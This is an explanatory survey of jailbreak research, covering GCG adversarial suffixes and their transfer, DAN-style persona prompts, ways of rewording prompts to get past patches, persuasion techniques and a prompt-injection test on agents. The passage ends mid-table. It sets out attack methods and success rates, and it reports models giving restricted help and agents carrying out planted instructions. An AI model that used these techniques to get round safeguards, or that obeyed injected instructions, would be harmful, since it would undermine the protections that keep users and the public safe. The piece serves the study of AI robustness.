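# Do jailbreak findings from small early models still hold for later frontier systems?

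## What jailbreak studies test and what they claim

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT online soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found 246 jailbreak papers from the next two years in just four curated reading lists, excluding benchmarks and surveys. Developers have since replaced most of the models in those papers, many of them several times. Whether a finding still holds depends a good deal on what the study tested and how much it claimed.

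### How a chat model comes to refuse

A developer builds a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large and varied body of text, and it picks up languages, facts and programming along with much that could do harm. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and, through refusal training, to decline harmful requests. Typically people, or another AI model, compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which supplied the field's most common explanation of why jailbreaks work, quotes this figure.

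Refusal training changes the model itself, but a company that offers the model to the public usually puts further protection around it. In *HarmBench*, a widely used test of attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) distinguish model-level defences, which alter the model, from system-level defences, which leave it unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. They name filtering as the most common defence in production. A filter may be a simple rule or a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also list safety instructions that the developer places before every conversation and methods that intervene while the model is writing its answer.

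To interpret a jailbreak result, readers need to know whether the study tested a model alone or a deployed system. A frontier system is one of the most capable models of its time, together with the filters and monitoring deployed around it. An input may defeat the model's refusal training and still fail because a filter blocks the answer. But a jailbroken model can sometimes write its answer in a form that the filter does not recognise. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) expect systems with guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than bare models, and to do better still when the model inside is itself resilient. Their first full results cover eight models whose parameters are public, so this expectation is still untested on their benchmark.

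### The parts of a study

A typical study takes a list of harmful requests and applies an attack to each one, which yields one or more altered prompts. It sends these to a target model, the model under attack. A judge (a rule, a model or a person) then decides whether each response counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge scores the attack as having worked. HarmBench computes it first for a single request, over all the prompts that an attack produces from it. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

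ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the harmful request, x₁ to x_N are the N prompts the attack made from it, f(xᵢ) is the target model's answer to prompt i, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an attack makes 20 prompts from one request and the judge accepts 5 of the answers, the rate is 25%. The judge compares each answer with the original request y, not the altered prompt, because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the attack may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows.

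A jailbreak's reported success rate depends heavily on what the study counts as a success. HarmBench counts an answer if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so even code that does not run can qualify. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its ability, but as a result the rate is weak evidence of how useful the answers would be. Later researchers used the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of answer quality that a jailbreak causes. Researchers still disagree about how strictly to judge answers, and some early results look quite different under a stricter standard.

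Results also depend on which requests a study uses. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares 17 attacks on nine models, reports that AdvBench, a 2023 list that many studies reuse, contains 24 requests about bombs. Its own list has 160 questions, each of which breaks at least one provider's usage policy. Without any attack, the nine models answered an average of 42% of these questions, mostly in categories such as political campaigning and tailored professional advice, where providers forbid more than their models refuse. On Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the unaltered questions. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to recognise the wording of well-known jailbreaks and refused for that reason.

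An attack's success rate can mislead in either direction without a baseline for how often the model answers plain requests unsafely. The main measure in the MLCommons benchmark is the resilience gap, which is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers under attack. Across the eight models tested, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

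Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the target model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, so an attacker can calculate how each small change to a prompt shifts the answer. With a closed model, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. The attacker can instead build the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then send the result to the real target. An attack transfers when it is built on one model and succeeds on another. Transfer can be weak. Chu and colleagues used nine methods to build prompts on the open model Vicuna, then tried them on the study's eight other models. The average success rate was 44%, against 40% for the same questions with no attack.

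An attacker can reuse a fixed prompt or procedure (a static attack) or redesign the attack against a particular defence (an adaptive attack). Adaptive attacks are the harder test, and a defence that stops every static attack on a list may still fail against one. The most serious result an attacker can report is a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets harmful answers across many requests in a domain, such as biological weapons.

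### Small open models and frontier systems

The same few models recur in jailbreak studies from 2023 and 2024. JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark from 2024, keeps a public archive of attack results. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu and colleagues found that the archive held 1,803 responses from just four models: Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Vicuna is an open chat model that the research group LMSYS released in March 2023, and Llama 2 is an open model from Meta. "13B" and "7B" give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were OpenAI's closed models of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, still tests Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, along with one newer small model, Qwen3-8B. It compares eight attacks on them using 50 requests from AdvBench.

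A small open model differs from a frontier system in several ways, including size, and these differences do not all affect attack success in the same direction. These versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 have 7 or 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion. A small model may be easy to fool, but it may also be too weak to follow a complicated attack. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-ran 11 attacks on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series, reports that attacks sometimes succeed less often on smaller models because these models fail to follow multistep instructions and produce something irrelevant.

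Training matters at least as much. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B are the same size and were released only a few months apart, yet the attacks in *JailbreakRadar* succeeded 72% of the time on Vicuna and 36% on Llama 2. In HarmBench, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 had the lowest average attack success rates of the existing open models. So some early open models did have defenses, and a finding that rests on Vicuna alone is much weaker evidence than one that also held on Llama 2.

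Downloaded models and deployed frontier systems also differ in their filters and in the access an attacker has. A researcher who downloads a model gets only the model, with no filters around it, and can attack the same copy for years. A company that runs a frontier system can watch the traffic, block an account or change the model without notice, and the attacker normally sees only the replies. Researchers had practical reasons to prefer small models, but a test on a downloaded copy of Vicuna omits much of what protects a deployed system.

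### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes to explain why jailbreaks work. They call one competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In the study's running example, which is deliberately mild, GPT-4 refused to say what tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the user also told it to begin its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. Instruction training rewards the model for obeying a harmless request about style, and once the reply has opened with agreement, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation.

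The paper tests this by changing the opening. On 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, an agreeable opening succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-4, while a neutral greeting succeeded 6% of the time. In a related attack, the user set rules that excluded the usual language of refusal. This succeeded on 25% of the requests, and on none when the rules were reversed to encourage refusal. Success evidently depended on what the instructions said, not just on the presence of extra text.

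The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more ground than refusal training, so a model gains abilities in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused the plain question about the stop sign but answered it when it was encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The model had presumably learned to read Base64 from its pretraining text, while its refusal training included few if any Base64 examples. The same attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo only because that model could not read Base64, so in this case gaining the ability also made a model vulnerable.

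Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger would not remove either cause. For competing objectives, they point to the training method of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. The method's objective penalizes drifting too far from the pretrained model and includes a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. Refusal must therefore compete with these terms even during refusal training, whatever the model's size. For mismatched generalization, they argue that a larger model gains new abilities, each of which needs its own protection.

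The evidence for this explanation was indirect. The authors could not inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models, so they designed attacks based on the two proposed causes and showed that the attacks worked. This supports the explanation without excluding others. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds its experiments on one of the two causes, mismatched generalization.

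### Four kinds of claim

A single jailbreak paper can make claims of very different reach, often without marking where one ends and the next begins:

- A prompt claim holds that a particular prompt works on a particular model. It is the narrowest, and one update to the model can end it.
- A procedure claim holds that a certain way of searching or rewriting finds prompts that work. It survives if the procedure still finds something when researchers run it afresh on a new model, even if all the old prompts are dead.
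- A weakness claim holds that models trained in a certain way share a flaw. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are claims of this kind.
- A scaling claim holds that some relation exists between a model's size and its robustness. HarmBench made one when it compared six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family.

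The results in *Jailbroken* show how a claim about a particular prompt can fail while a claim about the underlying weakness stays true. A role-play prompt then popular on a jailbreak-sharing website succeeded on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless control question in the same wrapping. Claude still had the underlying weakness, which a test of role-play alone would have missed. Two attacks that combined several simple techniques succeeded on 81% and 84% of the requests, and for every request, at least one of the 28 attacks tested succeeded. The paper calls this last test adaptive, though it only picks the best result from a fixed list.

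The claims can also differ in how long they hold. *JailbreakRadar* re-ran its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. On February 16, OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version, and the popular hand-written prompts largely stopped working. Three procedures that generate new prompts (GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP) held comparatively steady. GPT-4 kept the same version label throughout, and the results of most attacks on it changed little.

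Weakness claims last longer partly because they are harder to refute. A defender can attribute every failed prompt to a patch and count every new success as confirmation. To make the claim testable, the defender has to name in advance the inputs that should work, such as an encoding that the model reads fluently but that its refusal training probably left out. If later models refuse harmful requests in that encoding as reliably as in plain English, the claim has failed for those models. Success against a model with little refusal training shows almost nothing about the limits of refusal training, and neither does failure against a model that could not understand the input. The following eight cases examine which of these claims held for later models.

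## Machine-optimised suffixes

Until mid-2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand. That July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The search uses an open model to find a suffix, a short string of text that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Zou and colleagues found suffixes using small open models, then tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other closed models.

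The paper claimed that the search finds working strings on a model whose parameters the attacker has, and that these strings also work on closed models. Later tests gave very different results for the two claims.

### How the search works

GCG concentrates on the first few words of the answer. A harmful request has many possible answers, and one suffix should serve many requests, so the search does not aim at any particular harmful text. It tries to make the model open with a sentence of agreement that restates the request. As with the agreeable openings that Wei and colleagues tested, a model that has begun this way tends to continue. In symbols, the search tries to make this quantity small:

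L(s) = −log p(a | r + s)

Here r is the request, s is the suffix, a is the agreeing opening, and p is the probability the model gives to that opening. A lower L means the model is more likely to agree. To find a single suffix for many requests or several models, the search adds up L over all of them.

Suffixes are difficult to optimise because models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token cannot be changed slightly. Trying every replacement at every position would take far too long. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate a gradient, which roughly estimates how much each replacement would raise or lower L. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, calculates L exactly for a random sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. Companies that sell access to closed models do not supply gradients, so an attacker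 has to run the search on a surrogate and hope that the resulting suffix transfers to the closed model.

This also explains why the strings look like nonsense. L doesn't reward grammar or meaning, so the search keeps whatever token raises the probability of agreement and usually produces a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. But Zou and colleagues noticed that one string contained a readable phrase that more or less told the model to repeat the request with a word of agreement.

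### The first transfer results

The search worked very well, by the standards of the time, on the models it ran on. A single string optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B. AutoPrompt, the closest earlier method, matched it on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues built strings on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another family of open chat models, and tried them on 388 requests. The results for three of the closed models were as follows:

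| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| The request with an instruction to begin agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| The request with one suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| The request with several suffixes tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

The last row counts a success if any of the suffixes worked. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two OpenAI models, 87.9% and 53.6%. These are the study's best-known numbers, and they assume the attacker can try several suffixes. A single suffix did roughly half as well on GPT-3.5. The suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2, although they had succeeded 47.9% of the time on an earlier Claude model when the attacker could try them all.

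Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers who attack image classifiers had long known that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Vicuna's origins may therefore explain the highest transfer rate in the table better than any general property of language models does. The team had also shown its results to the companies before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working.

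### The fate of the published strings

At least one later set of suffixes did stop working. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on Vicuna for each of 100 harmful requests and sent the resulting strings to newer versions of the OpenAI models. The strings succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. After putting the strings in a public archive, the researchers repeated the test on June 5, 2024, and GCG succeeded only about 5% of the time on the GPT models. Nearly all of the drop was on GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 had started at 4%.

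Chao and colleagues think safety patches were the likely cause, but the re-test cannot show what kind. OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse these strings, blocked them with a filter, or improved the model more generally. Testing fresh strings, built after the update, would have helped to separate these possibilities. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) provides a partial check, reporting that newly generated strings of this kind still succeeded on about 15% of requests with GPT-4o, given 200 tries.

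The earlier drop on GPT-4, from 46.9% in 2023 to 4% in JailbreakBench, cannot be attributed to a patch alone, because the two studies used different methods. JailbreakBench tested a newer version of GPT-4 on different requests and did not give the attacker several strings to try on each request. Its judge also required specific harmful details, whereas Zou and colleagues had accepted a reasonable attempt. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's lower score than its published rates mainly to the harder requests and the stricter judge.

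The strings are also easy to spot. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and GCG suffixes are such text. In JailbreakBench, such a filter cut the strings' success rate from 80% to 3% on Vicuna and to zero on both OpenAI models. It did not reduce the success of a popular hand-written role-play prompt, which still worked 90% of the time on Vicuna. These attacks were static, and Chao and colleagues warn that strings designed to evade the filter might do better.

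The success of the published strings was thus a short-lived finding about particular prompts. A current model's resistance to them is weak evidence of safety, since its developer has had years to block them. Studies that replay old strings on new models mostly measure whether someone has blocked them.

### Transfer to unrelated and newer models

The claim that suffixes transfer between models is broader, and it could have held even if every published string had stopped working. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested it by running the search again and trying the new strings on 13 open models. They measured how much a string raised the success rate compared with the plain request. They judged success with Llama Guard, an open classifier, instead of the original study's keyword check.

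When suffixes were optimised on the same surrogate models that Zou and colleagues had used, they transferred to some models but not to others. They often worked on MPT-7B-Chat, an open chat model from 2023, but the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta. All three had been trained with preference optimisation, the usual form of refusal training, which relies on comparisons between answers. Transfer was particularly poor to the six of the 13 models that had received this kind of safety training.

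Using preference-trained models as surrogates did not help either. Meade and colleagues ran the search three times on each of nine such surrogates or pairs of surrogates, and none produced strings that transferred consistently. Strings built on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. Strings built on Llama-2-13B raised the success rate even on that same model by an average of only 4 percentage points.

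The study also found that a model can learn to refuse plain harmful requests but remain vulnerable to optimised suffixes. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to imitate the replies of the chat version. The imitation gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, averaged over five lists, so it looked about as safe as the original. But across the models that had learned safety from example answers alone, the search found working suffixes faster and more often than on preference-trained models. Much of the early work with GCG tested Vicuna, which belongs to this more vulnerable group, so the attack was almost bound to look strong.

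However, preference training cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 this way too, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not deny that transferable strings exist, but they conclude that most runs of GCG fail to find good strings, and that a string built on one set of models does not work on most others.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, extended the test to recent frontier models in June 2026. Their attack was not a jailbreak in the usual sense. They planted an instruction in data that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email or a calendar entry, and surrounded it with text from GCG. They counted a success only if the agent carried out the planted instruction, for instance by sending an email that the user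 had not asked for. They built the text on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and took only cases in which it had worked there at least some of the time. The success rates were:

| Target model | Text built for one task | Text built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the search ran) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
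| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The optimised text kept much of its effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times larger. It nearly always failed on models outside the family, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception.

Two things complicate the comparison with jailbreaks. The planted tasks were often ordinary actions that a model would perform for its own user, so the agent had to notice where the instruction came from, and refusal training may have played little part. GPT-5 also resisted planted instructions in general. When Hofer and colleagues attacked it directly with TAP, a method in which another language model writes and revises the attack in plain language, the success rate was only 4.7%. Some of the Qwen text's failure on GPT-5 would therefore have occurred with other attacks too.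 Over repeated attempts, however, the direct attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks, far more than the transferred text did on average.

These results suggest that suffixes do transfer between models, but mainly between related ones, where both come from the same developer or one was trained on the other's output. There is little evidence that a suffix found on any small open model will jailbreak any large closed one.

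### Why a string transfers at all

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why a meaningless string can, surprisingly, work on a model it was not made for. One is based on similarities between models, and the other on what the string does inside them.

According to the first account, attacks transfer because models represent text in similar ways. A model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and two models with similar training may arrange these numbers alike even if their parameters differ. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by training small models to copy Claude or GPT-4 from their output, then checking whether strings built on the copies work better on the originals. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a similar experiment on open models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. Across 20 models and 33 jailbreaks,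 an attack transferred more often when the two models had similar representations of harmless prompts and when the attack was strong on the model it came from. They then trained models on one another's harmless replies to make them more alike, and transfer increased. Because this step changed the similarity directly, it is better evidence than the correlation that similarity causes transfer.

The Qwen results fit this account well, as does the earlier link between Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Suffixes did not transfer between the closely related 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, but this is weak evidence against the account, because the suffixes often worked poorly even on the Llama models they were optimised on.

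The other account explains transfer by how models refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal representations. When they removed that direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. They also found that a GCG-type suffix suppressed the signal along this direction. On this view, a suffix transfers if it also pushes the new model away from its refusal direction.

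Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Transfer was more likely when the request alone activated the refusal direction only weakly and when the suffix pushed strongly away from that direction. The size of the suffix's effect in other directions also mattered, so refusal is not the only factor. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a much weaker predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other.

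The two accounts are compatible, because if two models arrange their representations in a similar way, a string that pushes one away from refusal is more likely to do the same to the other. The first account helps to predict which pairs of models are at risk, and the second describes what happens inside a model when it processes the string. The evidence for both comes from open models, because researchers need access to a model's internals to test them. For GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, nobody outside the companies can check whether the strings fail because the representations differ, because the developers trained against such text, or for some other reason.

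Zou and colleagues found that transfer improved during the first half of a long search and then declined, even as the suffix kept improving on the surrogate models. The later steps apparently fitted the suffix to peculiarities of those models.

### The claim that small-model attacks carry straight over

The summary of CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 24, 2026) seems to contradict this record. It refers to jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The statement carries some weight because the guest, Matt Fredrikson, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the head of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for frontier developers.

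However, the summary doesn't name any models or give success rates. Fredrikson co-wrote the GCG paper, so the most likely basis is the 2023 result. The wording fits this reading, since the sentence moves from those jailbreaks to newer attacks in which developers train AI attackers by reinforcement learning. Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a long interview from June 2026 with Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, who also co-wrote the GCG paper, contains no sign of a newer transfer result either. They explain that Gray Swan attacks frontier systems through prize competitions for people and with models it has trained for the purpose, but neither mentions GCG or strings carried over from small models.

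The statement in CyberScoop is fair for GPT-3.5 and partly fair for GPT-4, which were frontier models in 2023, but not for Claude 2. No published evidence supports it for systems in 2026, and the test by Hofer and colleagues is evidence against it for nonsense strings. It could still be true of other attacks, including those in ordinary language, even if GCG strings fail. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks in which the model plays a character transferred far more often than those written in cipher.

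### GCG as a test for open models

When researchers can inspect a model, they can use GCG to attack it directly instead of relying on transfer. GCG has been a standard test of open models since 2023, but its results are less stable than a standard test's should be.

Llama-2-7B is the clearest case of reported success rates differing for the same method, GCG. Zou and colleagues built a separate string for each request and reported a success rate of 56%. Chao and colleagues did the same using GCG's default settings and got 3%. They attribute most such differences to harder requests and a stricter judge. The requests probably explain less of this gap than the judge and the rest of the set-up, since the rate was still only 6%, or one success, on the 18 requests that JailbreakBench took from Zou and colleagues' list. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that published GCG rates on this model range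 from 23.7% to 88%. In its own re-run on Gemma and Llama 3.1, GCG did about as well as no attack.

Part of this spread comes from chance, because the search makes random choices and two runs on the same model can produce strings of very different quality. Meade and colleagues built three strings using the two Llama 2 models together, and two of the three failed to get a single harmful answer from either model. They therefore ask researchers to report how many runs they made and to test on many models.

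A low score is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model is robust or that the search got stuck. In JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on only 3% of requests to Llama 2. An attack that combined a hand-written prompt with random search succeeded on 90% of the same requests, with the same model and judge, so GCG's score alone would have made Llama 2 seem much safer than it was.

Hofer and colleagues also question whether the gradient helps much. They compared ordinary GCG with a version that proposed replacement tokens at random but was otherwise identical. On Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the ordinary one about 25%. The random version still had to calculate how likely each candidate made the desired answer, so it too needed more than the written replies. But the gradient step, which is computationally demanding and requires full access to the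 parameters, brought no visible benefit in that setting. TAP, which needs only the replies, reached about 45% on the same model in the main experiment, against 24% for GCG. It was also faster. On a high-end graphics processor, GCG took about 22 hours to build one text for many tasks, while TAP took about two and a half.

In 2026, a project called *Claudini* used automated research agents to find better search algorithms of this family, so a model that withstands the 2023 version may not withstand later ones.

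When researchers can inspect a model, they can still use GCG to show that it is vulnerable. If GCG finds a string that elicits harmful answers, and a careful judge confirms them, the model has a real weakness, even if the string fails on other models. But GCG's search is rather erratic, so when it finds nothing, researchers need to try stronger attacks before they can call the model robust.

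## Role-play, persuasion and false stories

Attackers can also write jailbreaks in ordinary language. They flatter the model, invent a respectable reason for the request, or tell the model to play a character with no rules. These attacks need no surrogate model or search, and they pass the perplexity filters that catch GCG suffixes.

The best-known early example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a prompt that ChatGPT users were sharing by January 8, 2023, less than six weeks after the chatbot's release. It told ChatGPT, repeatedly and at length, to play a character who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Users soon wrote many variants and competing prompts.

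### Persona prompts in the wild

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared jailbreaks only once.

The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these groups circulated for 42 days on average, compared with roughly 200 days for the 11 larger ones. The group with the original DAN prompt lasted 276 days and ended in October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. These figures measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, which is only loosely related to how long the prompt worked. A few groups were still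 active when data collection ended, so they may have lasted longer than the data show.

To measure success, the team took five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and combined them with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the subject was not enough. The averages across all topics were:

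| Target model | Plain question | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM-6B (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly-7B (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The rates for plain questions are high, as in *JailbreakRadar*, because the models readily answered questions on topics such as political lobbying and legal opinions. Questions about illegal activity show the effect of jailbreaks more clearly. GPT-4 answered 1.3% of these when asked plainly, 54.4% with the average jailbreak prompt and all of them with the most effective one. Dolly had no preference training and answered most questions even without a jailbreak.

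People had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, yet the best ones also worked on models from four other developers. Early persona prompts therefore transferred much more reliably than GCG suffixes, probably because every chat model learns to follow instructions about how to behave, and the persona prompts relied on this.

### The same prompts on later versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested one persona prompt on successive versions of OpenAI's models. The prompt, which had the most votes on a large jailbreak-sharing website, instructed the model to play an amoral, unfiltered chatbot in a story. They combined it with 100 sensitive questions and labelled every answer by hand.

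Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, the jailbreak prompt's success rate fell from 78% to 31%. On GPT-3.5, it fell only from 100% to 96%. GPT-4 also answered fewer of the questions when they were asked without the prompt, down from 21% to 5%, so OpenAI had probably done more than block one prompt. Chen and colleagues suspect a stronger safety layer.

Another of their results suggests that part of the drop occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. The March version followed a simple instruction about the format of its answer 99.5% of the time, and the June version did so 0.5% of the time. A persona prompt is a long set of instructions, so a model that has become worse at following instructions will miss some of them.

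GPT-3.5 changed later in the year. Shen and colleagues ran their prompts on three of its versions:

| GPT-3.5 version | Plain question | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

In both studies, the June update made little difference to GPT-3.5. The November update stopped most of the prompts from working, and the model then answered a plain question four times as often as one wrapped in an average jailbreak. *JailbreakRadar* later found a milder form of this effect on Llama 3.1. Less popular prompts held up slightly better against the November update. In a sample from the smaller groups, the average success rate was 16.2%, and three prompts still worked more than 80% of the time.

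OpenAI gave each of these versions its own label, so researchers could compare them. Providers can also update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Jailbreak results for commercial models should therefore include the test date as well as the model name.

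### What the patch removed

Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, including simple sums, into jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. The November version of GPT-3.5 refused those too. The model, or a filter in front of it, was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question inside it. The model answered plain questions on restricted topics as readily as before.

The researchers then reworded the prompts and recovered much of the lost success. With typing errors in up to a tenth of the words, the best prompt worked 85.7% of the time instead of 47.7%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised the best rate to 60%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's score.

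A provider can filter out text that resembles known jailbreaks or train the model to refuse them. Both methods rely on prompts that people have already used, and the system learns to detect whatever those prompts have in common, which could just as easily be a stock phrase or a character's name as the trick itself. A new prompt that uses the same trick in different words can then get past the patch. Shen and colleagues could only infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, so nobody outside the company knows which method it used.

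The weakness itself is harder to remove because novelists, teachers and people who play text games need a model that can stay in character. Shen and colleagues found that most of the jailbreaks were similar in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so a filter that judged prompts by meaning would also block many harmless ones.

Checking the model's answer avoids this difficulty, since a harmful answer is harmful whichever character gives it. The tools available in 2023 did this only moderately well. OpenAI's moderation service lowered the success rate of the most effective jailbreak prompt on GPT-3.5 by 43 percentage points, but lowered the average prompt's rate by only 9.

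A fair re-test on a current model would need new personas that express the same idea in different words, just as a re-test of GCG would need new strings.

### Classic persuasion techniques

Research on persuasion comes closer to such a re-test, because it examines a type of appeal rather than a particular text. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven techniques that psychologists have long studied in people. They draw on authority, flattery, favours, time pressure, what other people do, shared identity (which the researchers call unity) and commitment, in which the user first gets a smaller request granted. Commitment is the simplest case of gradual escalation over several turns.

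The target model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Half of the conversations used one of the techniques, and the other half used a matched prompt without it. Another language model judged the answers. The model complied in 33.3% of the conversations without persuasion and 72.0% of those with it.

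When the researchers added other insults and drugs, for a total of 70,000 conversations, the average gain from persuasion shrank from 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped in only half of the conversations. In the rest, the rates were already too close to 0% or 100% for persuasion to make much difference.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then ran a larger study on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three were set to reason before answering. Across 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The results for the drug requests in the two studies were:

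| Technique | 2025, without | 2025, with | 2026, without | 2026, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
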